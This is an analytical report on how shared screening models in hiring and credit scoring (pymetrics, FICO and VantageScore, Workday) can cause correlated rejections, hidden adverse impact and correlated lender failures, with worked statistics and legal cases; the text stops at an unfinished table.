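Applicants might face repeated rejections in any hiring market, even without a shared vendor. To check this, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Some of these companies may have used screening software, but probably not all from the same vendor. Employers contacted the applicant in about a quarter of cases.

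Kline and colleagues generally did not send the same résumé twice, so Bommasani and colleagues had to decide which résumés counted as one applicant. They grouped résumés that had the same name, race, gender, age group, clubs and pronouns, and that agreed on whether the applicant had an associate degree. The home address could differ, because Kline and colleagues had chosen addresses near each job. The results were close to the independence baseline:

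| Applications per invented applicant | Invented applicants | No contact from any employer, predicted | No contact from any employer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Across all the groups, the chi-squared value was 20.05, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high 69% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to centralized screening by one vendor rather than common to all hiring.

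The comparison can't support much of that conclusion, because the invented applicants hardly differed in ways that mattered to employers. Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Most of the traits that define an "applicant" in the regrouped data also made little difference. According to *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by the research network J-PAL, applicants' degrees, their political, academic or LGBTQ+ clubs, and their use of gender-neutral pronouns did not significantly affect whether employers contacted them.

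Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which is too small a gap to produce a visible excess of applicants who hear from nobody. Suppose employers ignore half of the applicants 75% of the time and the other half 77.1% of the time. After ten applications, 6.53% of applicants would hear from nobody, compared with 6.47% if everyone faced the average rate. A test on a few hundred invented applicants could not detect that difference.

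Real applicants differ much more than near-identical résumés do. Some have better experience or clearer writing, which helps them wherever they apply. Employers that share nothing may therefore agree about real people even though their decisions about those résumés look independent. A more informative comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use different vendors, or none.

Bommasani and colleagues list other differences between the two datasets. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics data include jobs up to director level, and London is the most common city among the applicants. Employers contacted 23% to 25% of the invented applicants, while pymetrics recommended more than half of the real ones. The baseline adjusts for this difference in rates, but no adjustment can add the variation between applicants that the experiment's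 design removed.

### Why would the same people keep failing?

Lasting differences between applicants could produce much of the excess in the pymetrics data, as in the earlier example of five employers that share nothing. Suppose a quarter of applicants fail any given screen 78% of the time, the rest fail 30% of the time, and each person's results are otherwise independent. The average rejection rate is then 42%. About 10% of applicants who take four screens fail all four, and about 2% of those who take ten fail all ten. These rates are not far from what Bommasani and colleagues observed.

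Several explanations would produce the same pattern of rejections, but only some of them involve a mistake. The people who keep failing might lack something that employers need. If the games measure planning well and most of the jobs require it, employers with good tests of their own would reject many of the same people. Alternatively, the games might underrate these applicants. Someone who played badly one day would keep that result for 330 days, and someone who isn't used to such games might play badly every time. The models could also agree because the staff of large companies resemble each other in ways that have little to do with their work.

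Researchers might be able to measure how much bad luck on the day contributes to the excess by comparing people who applied twice within 330 days, and so had one set of game results, with people who waited longer and played again. If playing again made a second rejection much less likely, part of the excess would come from chance results that pymetrics had reused. Bommasani and colleagues don't report this comparison, and their access to the data ended in December 2025.

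Even that test couldn't distinguish a lasting weakness in an applicant from a lasting mistake by the model. That would require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to let a random selection of applicants past the first stage, whatever the model recommends, and see how they do, which would provide some of this evidence. Bana also recommends repeating this regularly, since jobs may change faster than the models do.

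Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that having no outside measure of applicant quality limits what they can conclude about homogenization. Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. The researchers also had no data on final hiring outcomes. Someone who failed every pymetrics screen may have found a job elsewhere. And if employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, one person's rejection improves another's chances.

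### The four-fifths rule

Showing that a model disadvantages a racial group doesn't require knowing who was good at the job. The first test under US employment law is for adverse impact, which occurs when one group's selection rate is substantially and statistically significantly below that of the most selected group. Under guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a difference is substantial if the lower rate is less than four fifths of the higher one.

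For example, suppose 400 White and 100 Black people apply for a position, and the model recommends 240 of the White applicants (60%) and 45 of the Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. To check that the gap isn't just chance, Bommasani and colleagues divide it by its standard error:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.57 × 0.43 × (1/400 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.7

Here 0.57 is the share of all 500 applicants whom the model recommended, and 0.43 is the share it didn't. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant, so this position shows adverse impact. If only 80 White and 20 Black people had applied, with the same selection rates, z would be about 1.2 and the position would not count as showing adverse impact.

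The researchers tested positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. When they test hundreds of positions, some will look discriminatory by chance, so they applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms below 5%. Pooling all the applications gives a very different result from testing each position:

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
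|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

In the pooled data, every group is well above the four-fifths threshold. But 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one position that showed adverse impact against Black people, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 18.5% and 14.7%. Without the correction for false alarms, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6%. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figure may matter too, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

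If each position that failed the test had recommended every group at the rate of its most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have passed. Dividing by the number of applications gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants.

### How pooling hid the disparities

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains the contrast with a hypothetical vendor whose software often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two biases cancel out in the average. Bana told Smith that this is roughly the pattern they found.

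The published figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. If strong biases in opposite directions had canceled out, many positions should have shown adverse impact against White applicants, but only four did. With dilution, the average can look acceptable because most positions have small gaps and only a few have large ones. Suppose ten positions each receive the same number of Black and White applicants and recommend 58% of the White applicants. Nine of them recommend 56% of the Black applicants, and the tenth recommends 29%. The tenth position has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the ratio for all ten together is 0.92.

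Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. In sales, 2 of 64 did. Because some positions drew many more applicants than others, fewer than a quarter of the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants accounted for 80% of the affected applications.

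These results are weaker evidence about monoculture than the repeated rejections are. Black applicants who applied to positions with adverse impact sent an average of only 1.1 applications to them, so few faced it repeatedly in this dataset. An employer using a model it had built for itself could have produced the same disparity. But the vendor used the same games and methods at 156 companies, so a weakness in the method could appear at many of them.

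Stanford HAI's summary also says that the tools "increase racial bias". The study can't establish this because it doesn't show whom the same employers would have selected without pymetrics, and human recruiters might have been better or worse. The summary says that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but these are percentages of applications, not applicants.

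Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some affected people and positions. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule is a useful benchmark but not the law.

The models had no direct information about race. Bana guesses that some of the behavior the games measure is correlated with race, though the study didn't test this. Bana also suspects that the employees used for training were not very diverse, so the models favored people who played like the existing staff. In the balloon game, for example, avoiding risk means something different to a person living at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal, so a neutral measure could become biased.

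### Earlier checks of the same vendor

pymetrics had built its business partly on avoiding such disparities. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it proactively removed bias from each algorithm to comply with EEOC rules. Its own researchers had published an analysis of 60 models built for 26 employers, in which the average ratio of Black to White selection rates was 0.93. But the ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so some of the models were probably below 0.8 even then. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, reporting only aggregate results can't reveal which jobs have a problem.

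Wilson and colleagues had also audited pymetrics's software in 2020. The company paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University before it received the findings, and four of its employees are among the paper's eight authors. The auditors examined the code and records for seven completed models, including the full data for one. They confirmed that the software tested each model against the four-fifths rule and that the models didn't use race or gender as an input. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the employee data, and failed.

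pymetrics passed the audit, but the test that the auditors checked did not involve the people who would apply for the job. Before releasing a model, the company ran it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each racial group. A model had to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 in this group. If it didn't, pymetrics retrained or abandoned it.

A model can pass this test and still show adverse impact later. Suppose it recommends 60% of White players and 54% of Black players in the reference group, a ratio of 0.9. A bank's graduate program might then attract White applicants who play more like its existing staff than White players in the reference group do, while its Black applicants play much like those in the reference group. If the model recommends 75% of these White applicants and 54% of the Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.72.

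Wilson and colleagues warned that the reference group might not represent actual job seekers. They were reassured by the company's statement that it kept testing models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed, but they didn't audit those later tests. Bommasani and colleagues' results suggest that the later tests missed some failing models, or caught them only after many people had applied. By agreement or for lack of expertise, the audit also didn't examine combinations of race and gender, or whether the games predict job performance.

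Bommasani and colleagues found that 43.8% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The figure was 35.4% for Black men and 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. The higher figures for Black women and Black men may come partly from the method. The test compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, and dividing applicants into more and smaller groups tends to raise that highest rate.

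Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't make a selection method illegal by itself. Legally, it also matters whether pymetrics or its clients could have met the same business need with a less discriminatory model, but Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell.

Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, still presents the assessments as fair. Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* describes an audit by the firm BABL AI for New York City's law on hiring software, and says candidates of different races and genders have "nearly equal chances of advancing". That could be true on average even if some positions have large disparities. Bommasani and colleagues read the city's guidance as telling auditors to pool data from different employers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver did not respond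 to Fortune's request for comment on the study.

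## Credit scores and lenders that fail together

The pymetrics data couldn't show how rejected applicants would have performed. Lending offers better evidence, because someone who can't get a mortgage may still have a car loan or a credit card, and lenders record whether that person repays it. Lenders have also shared screening models for much longer than employers. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, introduced a general-purpose version in 1989. A person's score can now affect applications for a mortgage, an insurance policy or a rented home.

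### How a credit file becomes a score

Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most American adults. Lenders typically send the bureaus monthly reports on each account, including the balance, the credit limit and any missed payments. The bureaus add bankruptcies and debts sent to collection agencies.

A scoring formula turns a person's credit file into a number, usually between 300 and 850. To build the formula, developers take a large set of old files and check which borrowers fell seriously behind over the next two years. They give the most weight to whatever best separated those borrowers from the rest. According to FICO, payment history accounts for about 35% of its score and the amount a person owes for about 30%.

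Lenders set their own cutoffs and also consider income and collateral, but a mistake in a borrower's credit file affects every lender that relies on it. If a bank wrongly reports a missed payment to all three bureaus, the borrower's score drops wherever they apply.

A mistake in only one bureau's file does less damage if lenders check the others. Mortgage lenders have traditionally ordered files from all three bureaus and used the middle score. If an applicant scores 740 and 735 at two bureaus but 640 at the third because of an error, a mortgage lender uses 735, while a credit card company that checks only the third bureau uses 640.

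In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission reported on about 1,000 consumers who had checked their credit files with expert help. One in four found a possible error that could affect their score, and one in five got a bureau to correct something. For about one in 20, the corrections changed a score by more than 25 points. The same share of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files would be ten million people. One advantage of sharing files is that a correction at the bureau reaches every lender that uses them.

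### Less information about some borrowers

A file can also be accurate but thin, with few accounts or a short history. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used TransUnion's records on 50 million people to measure how well scores work for different groups. They studied VantageScore 3.0, an earlier version of FICO's main rival. For people who had failed to get a mortgage, they used later defaults on other loans as a substitute for mortgage defaults. Among people who did get mortgages, the two kinds of default were closely related, which supports the substitution.

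The score's accuracy was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Accuracy here means the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above one who defaults.

One possible cause of the gap was that the formula fit some groups poorly. Blattner and Nelson tested this by fitting a separate model for each group, and by giving disadvantaged groups more weight in a single model. Neither change closed much of the gap, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of facts from each file. Differences in the files, such as the number of accounts and past defaults, explained about half of it. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no default on record.

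If lenders replaced one formula with several, they would therefore still know less about these borrowers, unless the new formulas used other information.

Blattner and Nelson also estimated the noise in the scores from lenders' decisions. Its standard deviation was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. To see how noise can lead to rejection, suppose borrowers' true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a score equals true quality plus noise. A lender approves people whom it expects to be at least 1 point above average. Because scores are noisy, it moves its estimate of each person toward the average:

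estimated quality = score / (1 + n²),

where n is the standard deviation of the noise and scores count from the average. If n is 0.5, an applicant needs a score of 1.25. If n is 2.2 times as high, or 1.1, the applicant needs 2.21. A borrower whose true quality is 1.5 gets approved 69% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second.

Whether a noisy score helps or hurts an applicant depends on the lender's cutoff. If the lender were willing to approve the average borrower, moving its estimates toward the average would help people with low, noisy scores. In the mortgage market, though, Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for minority and other applicants would shrink the gap in their approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have approved anyway. Their model leaves out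 interest rates and assumes that lenders know how precise each score is.

Rejection can also keep a file thin. A person who can't borrow has no payments to report, so the next lender has little new information. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", meaning that past access to credit affects later access.

### Ten lenders with the same forecast

Lenders that make the same mistakes may also lose money at the same time. Suppose ten lenders of equal size each forecast the share of their loans that will go bad. Each forecast's error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the correlation between any two lenders' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the average error is

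2 × √((1 + 9ρ) / 10).

If the errors follow a bell curve, this also determines how often average losses exceed the forecasts by at least 3 points:

| Correlation between lenders' errors | Standard deviation of the average error | Chance that average losses are at least 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | About 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 6.7% |

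Each lender alone has a 6.7% chance of a miss that large, whatever the correlation, so checking lenders one at a time would again show no difference. The correlation matters because a healthy bank can take over a failed bank's loans, but no bank can do so if they all fail together.

Partial variety removes little of the shared risk. Cutting the correlation from 1 to 0.5 lowers the standard deviation by only about a quarter. Adding lenders hardly helps, since the standard deviation would still be 1.41 at a correlation of 0.5 even with an unlimited number of them. Partial variety is still useful because the same cut in correlation lowers the chance of a very large miss by about two thirds.

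Using different models can't reduce the correlation to zero, because a recession hurts borrowers at every lender. Assuming a bell curve may also understate how often lenders fail together, since errors that seem only loosely related in ordinary years can become much more alike in a crisis.

### How mortgage models failed

The US subprime mortgage market, which served borrowers with weaker credit, is the clearest real case of such a failure. An and colleagues (2012) fitted a default model to subprime loans from 2003 and found that it underpredicted defaults on loans from 2006 by roughly 40%.

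Falling house prices explain part of such errors, but lenders had also changed how they chose borrowers. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, examined subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006 that lenders had securitized, or bundled and sold to investors. The investors received only some of the facts a lender could learn about each borrower. As securitization grew, lenders had a reason to make loans that looked good on the reported facts, even when other information suggested a weaker borrower. Lenders came to set interest rates using only what they reported to investors.

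The neglected information included things a loan officer might learn by talking to the borrower. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a summary of the research, gives job security and expected large expenses as examples.

Suppose half of the applicants with a certain credit score have secure jobs and default 4% of the time, while the other half have insecure jobs and default 12% of the time. A lender that keeps its loans asks about jobs and turns away three quarters of the second group, so 5.6% of its borrowers with that score default. A model fitted to these loans will predict a 5.6% default rate for anyone with that score. If the lender then starts selling its loans to investors who look only at the score, it has less reason to ask about jobs. Once it approves everyone with that score, the default rate rises to 8%, but the model still predicts 5.6%.

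Every investor who relies on the model now makes the same mistake, although the formula hasn't changed and the applicants are no worse than before. The model was accurate because lenders were using information it didn't contain, and it became inaccurate when they relied too much on the model. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that statistical patterns may break down when people change their behavior in response to policies based on them.

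People gain more from gaming a screening method when many firms use it. A loan that looks good on the reported facts appeals to every investor who relies on them. If investors used different methods, the lender would have to satisfy each one. Job applicants have a similar incentive to tailor their CVs if many employers' models give higher scores to the same terms.

Rajan and colleagues' evidence doesn't show how the market would have performed if investors had used a variety of models. If those models had all used the same reported facts, lenders could still have neglected the same unreported ones. Default models have also failed in periods when private firms securitized hardly any mortgages, so gaming can't explain every failure.

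### When lenders compete less

Borrowers who get a loan can also be worse off if lenders use similar models to set prices. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that sell the same product. Each firm predicts whether a customer would pay full price and offers a discount to those it predicts would not. The accuracy of the predictions stays the same, but the two firms' errors can range from independent to identical.

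If both firms' predictions are right 80% of the time, the customer's chance of getting at least one discount is as follows:

| Customer | Independent errors | Identical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay full price | 36% | 20% |
| Would pay only the discounted price | 96% | 80% |

Each firm offers as many discounts in one column as in the other. But when the firms' predictions are identical, a customer who is denied a discount by one firm can't get one from the other. Some customers pay more, and others can't afford to buy at all. Jo and colleagues prove that customers always do worse as the correlation between the predictions rises, provided both firms still follow them.

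Whether the firms gain depends on how much customers shop around. In the model, σ is the chance that a customer who would pay full price does so even though the other firm offers a discount. A low σ means that customers usually find the cheaper offer. Let R be the profit on a full-price sale divided by the profit on a discounted one, and θ the share of customers who would pay full price. Firms prefer more correlated predictions when

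σ < (Rθ − 1) / (2θ(R − 1)).

If R is 3 and θ is 0.75, this limit is about 0.42. Since σ can't exceed 0.5, firms gain from correlation unless customers hardly care about price. With 80% accuracy and a σ of 0.1, each firm earns about 8% more with identical predictions than with independent ones. A firm that offers full price no longer has to worry that its rival will offer the same customer a discount.

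Firms may even accept worse predictions to get this benefit. With the same R, θ and σ, they would rather share a model with 60% accuracy than use separate ones with 72%. Sharing a model here can make both firms better off at their customers' expense, whereas in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model it could make both firms worse off.

Using separate, more accurate models is also stable, because neither firm gains by switching alone. Jo and colleagues suggest that a firm that publicly adopts a less accurate model may be inviting its rival to do the same. They argue that competition law should treat deliberately choosing a correlated model as possible collusion.

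They also tested the idea with Census data from California, using two firms that each predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But when both firms used logistic regression, their errors were more similar, and in some simulated markets they earned more. The experiment used real incomes but no real prices or purchases, so it shows only that common modeling choices can correlate firms' errors enough to change which model is more profitable.

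The model fits loans less well because it assumes that every customer costs the same to serve, but borrowers who default cost the lender more. If lenders judge risk independently, the one offering the lowest rate may be the one that most underestimated the risk, so lenders may raise their rates to protect themselves. A shared score reduces that danger, which could make them compete harder. The result therefore applies best to the part of an interest rate that doesn't reflect risk, such as an extra markup for borrowers who seem unlikely to compare offers. Jo and colleagues present their model as an illustration of what could happen and leave tests in real markets to future work.

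### What has gone wrong so far

Suppliers have sometimes failed many lenders at once. For about three weeks in March and April 2022, a coding error at Equifax changed some of the credit scores the company sent to lenders. Equifax said scores moved by 25 points or more for fewer than 300,000 people. An outage usually delays decisions rather than changing them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks.

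Financial authorities are more concerned about larger failures. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned that advances in AI are deepening connections across the financial system through shared technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered what could happen if AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information. The agents could, for example, amplify market swings.

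The European Central Bank published a similar warning that month, which listed credit scoring among the growing uses of AI. It found that institutions with a common supplier could face the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, had already told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. His letter was mainly about cyberattacks, which could disable a shared supplier without making its predictions wrong.

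The best figures on dependence come from a survey by two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that outside suppliers provided 39% of their AI systems, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems firms considered most important, the share rose from 35% to 53%. The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported in that category.

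Sharing a cloud supplier can expose two lenders to the same outage, but it doesn't give them the same model. Figures on model suppliers are more relevant to shared mistakes. In the 2024 survey, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of those that firms named, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). But some of these providers' models may be used for work unrelated to lending.

AI agents also make few lending decisions so far. No more than 9% of the firms that answered the full 2026 survey expected to use them within the next year for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes. Earlier that year, the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that AI was moving into uses that matter more for financial stability, including credit risk assessment.

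Regulators have little information about whether lenders' models make the same mistakes. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Many respondents asked firms about outside suppliers, but few collected data on whether AI was making firms' behavior in markets more alike. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Even counting suppliers is difficult, because some firms report a model they bought and modified as external, while others report it as their own.

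In June 2026, the FSB proposed 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). Such practices may help a firm manage its own models, but finding correlated errors would require comparing predictions across lenders.

### A second credit score for mortgages

The US mortgage market is trying a limited variety of credit scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders and securitize them, relied for many years on older versions of the FICO score. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), has approved VantageScore 4.0 as an alternative. In September 2026, the FHFA ended a limited rollout and opened the new score to all lenders that sell to the two companies, according to Once (2026), in *FHFA opens VantageScore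 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*.

Lenders have adopted VantageScore 4.0 quickly. Finkelstein (2026) reported in *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* that in mid-August, two of the largest lenders, UWM and Rocket, were each using it for over 30% of the loans they sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In September, 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore, according to Bolivar (2026) in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*. By late November, the score had over 20% of the mortgage securitization market, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. These figures measure different things, and an application that includes a VantageScore may also include a FICO score.

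Some lenders remain reluctant to adopt the new score. *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) cites a 44-year veteran of the industry who expects it to take a long time to become standard. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had yet to adopt a third option, FICO 10T, in late September, according to *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026).

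The two scores can differ because the older FICO formulas mostly consider a person's balances at one moment, while VantageScore 4.0 also uses trended data, which show how balances have changed over time. Two people who each owe $3,000 today may look much the same to a lender that uses the older score, but trended data let the lender distinguish someone who normally pays off the whole balance from someone whose debt has grown every month. Sexton (2026), in *How a credit veteran wants brokers to think about VantageScore 4.0*, reports that trended data, thin files and holiday balances affect who gains from the change.

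But both scores depend on the same three bureaus' files, and the bureaus jointly own VantageScore. A missed payment recorded in error can lower both scores. Changes to reporting rules can also remove the same information from both. During the pandemic, a US law required lenders that let borrowers delay payments to keep reporting many of them as up to date. This protected borrowers' credit but made the files less informative about who was in financial trouble, whichever formula a lender used.

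A second score protects borrowers less when more of its errors come from the files both scores share. Suppose four fifths of the variance in each score's errors comes from the file and the rest from the formula. If the formulas' own errors are independent, the correlation between the two scores' errors is 0.8. If each score wrongly rejects 20% of reliable borrowers, both reject about 13%, compared with 4% if their errors were fully independent. A second score would therefore give about a third of those wrongly rejected under the first another chance, but only if they found a lender that used it.

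A consumer's score also depends on which credit files the lender orders. Some in the industry want mortgage lenders to order files from two bureaus instead of three. This would not make consumers any more likely to repay, but analysts at Bank of America Securities say it would raise consumers' scores under either formula, according to Finkelstein (2026), in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*.

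Having two scores may also create a new way to game the system. As of September 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac priced loans the same way under VantageScore 4.0 and the older FICO score, according to Sinnock. If lenders can see both scores before deciding which to submit, they have a reason to submit the higher one. If each score's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.8, choosing the higher one would inflate the average submitted score by about five points. The lower score would have underrated some of the borrowers who benefited, and the higher score would have overrated others.

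## Lawsuits and rules on vendors that screen for many employers

Borrowers can have mistakes in their credit files corrected, but job applicants rarely see the score a hiring vendor gives them, and many don't know it exists. Those who suspect software keeps rejecting them have mostly had to rely on discrimination law, which protects people from unequal treatment but generally not from arbitrary mistakes.

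### Kyle Behm and seven employers

In 2012, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied online for hourly jobs at seven companies, and all seven rejected him. His father, a lawyer, blamed the personality tests in the applications and filed discrimination charges with the EEOC, according to ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* On such tests, RadioShack asked applicants whether they had many mood changes in a day, and McDonald's asked whether they took some time to feel happy again after something very bad happened, according to the newspaper article *Are workplace personality tests fair?*

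The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from using tests that screen out people with disabilities, unless the tests are related to the job and necessary for the business. It also bars medical examinations before a job offer, so a personality test can be illegal if it amounts to a test for mental illness.

The EEOC added the charges against two of the companies, Kroger and PetSmart, to an investigation it had already begun. Kroger's test had come up in an earlier EEOC case. According to DCI Consulting's *EEOC V. KRONOS*, in 2007 the agency took up the case of an applicant with hearing and speech impairments. Kroger had rejected the applicant for a cashier job after a poor result on a test from the vendor Kronos. The EEOC demanded any studies of the test's validity.

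EEOC charges are confidential unless the agency sues, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the tests discriminated against Behm. It is also unclear whether all seven companies used the same test. Behm could have failed different tests that had similar questions about mood.

### Derek Mobley's case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says matched the one he was already doing there as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

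According to the law firm Proskauer, the court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because Mobley hadn't shown that Workday was an employment agency. His amended complaint added the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this theory in her July 12, 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*.

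Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin held that a vendor can therefore be liable itself if employers delegate a traditional hiring task to it, such as rejecting applicants. Workday's tools allegedly take part in deciding whom to hire, unlike a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the program takes no part in the decision.

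At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor whose software secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know about the screening, so nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. This reasoning matters for monoculture because a vendor's clients may all be unaware of a flaw that affects the same applicants.

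Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally, but let the disparate impact claim proceed. Under that legal theory, a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in a complaint are true, so the ruling established only that the claim was plausible.

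### What can 100 rejections prove?

Lin treated Mobley's rejections as evidence of a wider pattern. She compared them to an ordinary case in which one employer rejected more than 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics. But if one model evaluated Mobley every time, the rejections may all repeat a single judgment. They could then suggest a common cause without showing how the model treats other Black, older or disabled applicants.

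The rejections could also have happened without a shared model. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had an independent 7.6% chance of an offer, 100 rejections in a row would happen about 0.04% of the time. If an applicant's chance were only 2%, because of stiff competition or a poor fit, it would happen 13% of the time. A long run of rejections is a good reason to investigate, but a disparate impact claim ultimately requires data on other applicants.

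### One model or one platform?

On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 24, 2020, but not recommended. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin accepted that Mobley had alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system. She did not yet decide whether the system really works in a unified way.

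The plaintiffs challenge three Workday features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two different companies built them with different training data, and that each customer decides which to turn on, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One of those companies was HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Workday called HiredScore "a separate product", PPC Land reports, but in July 2025 Judge Lin extended the collective to applicants whom HiredScore's features had scored.

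The public record therefore shows that employers shared a platform, but not that one shared model rejected the same people everywhere. Candidate Skills Match may be the closest to such a model, since many employers can use it, but its rating depends on the job posting. The same résumé can be a "strong" match at one employer and a "low" match at another.

Workday also says that, by the plaintiffs' own account, they were rejected or heard nothing both from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, fewer than a fifth of these employers had used the features. This could be strong evidence against the plaintiffs' explanation, but it comes from Workday's brief, and similar outcomes don't show that the two groups had equal rejection rates for comparable jobs.

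Mobley's complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporate assessments from pymetrics, the vendor in the study of four million applications. Workday's lawyer told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI. If so, employers on Workday's platform could still share a model, but another vendor would supply it. The court has made no finding on this.

| Question | Plaintiffs | Workday | Court, as of early December 2026 |
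|---|---|---|---|
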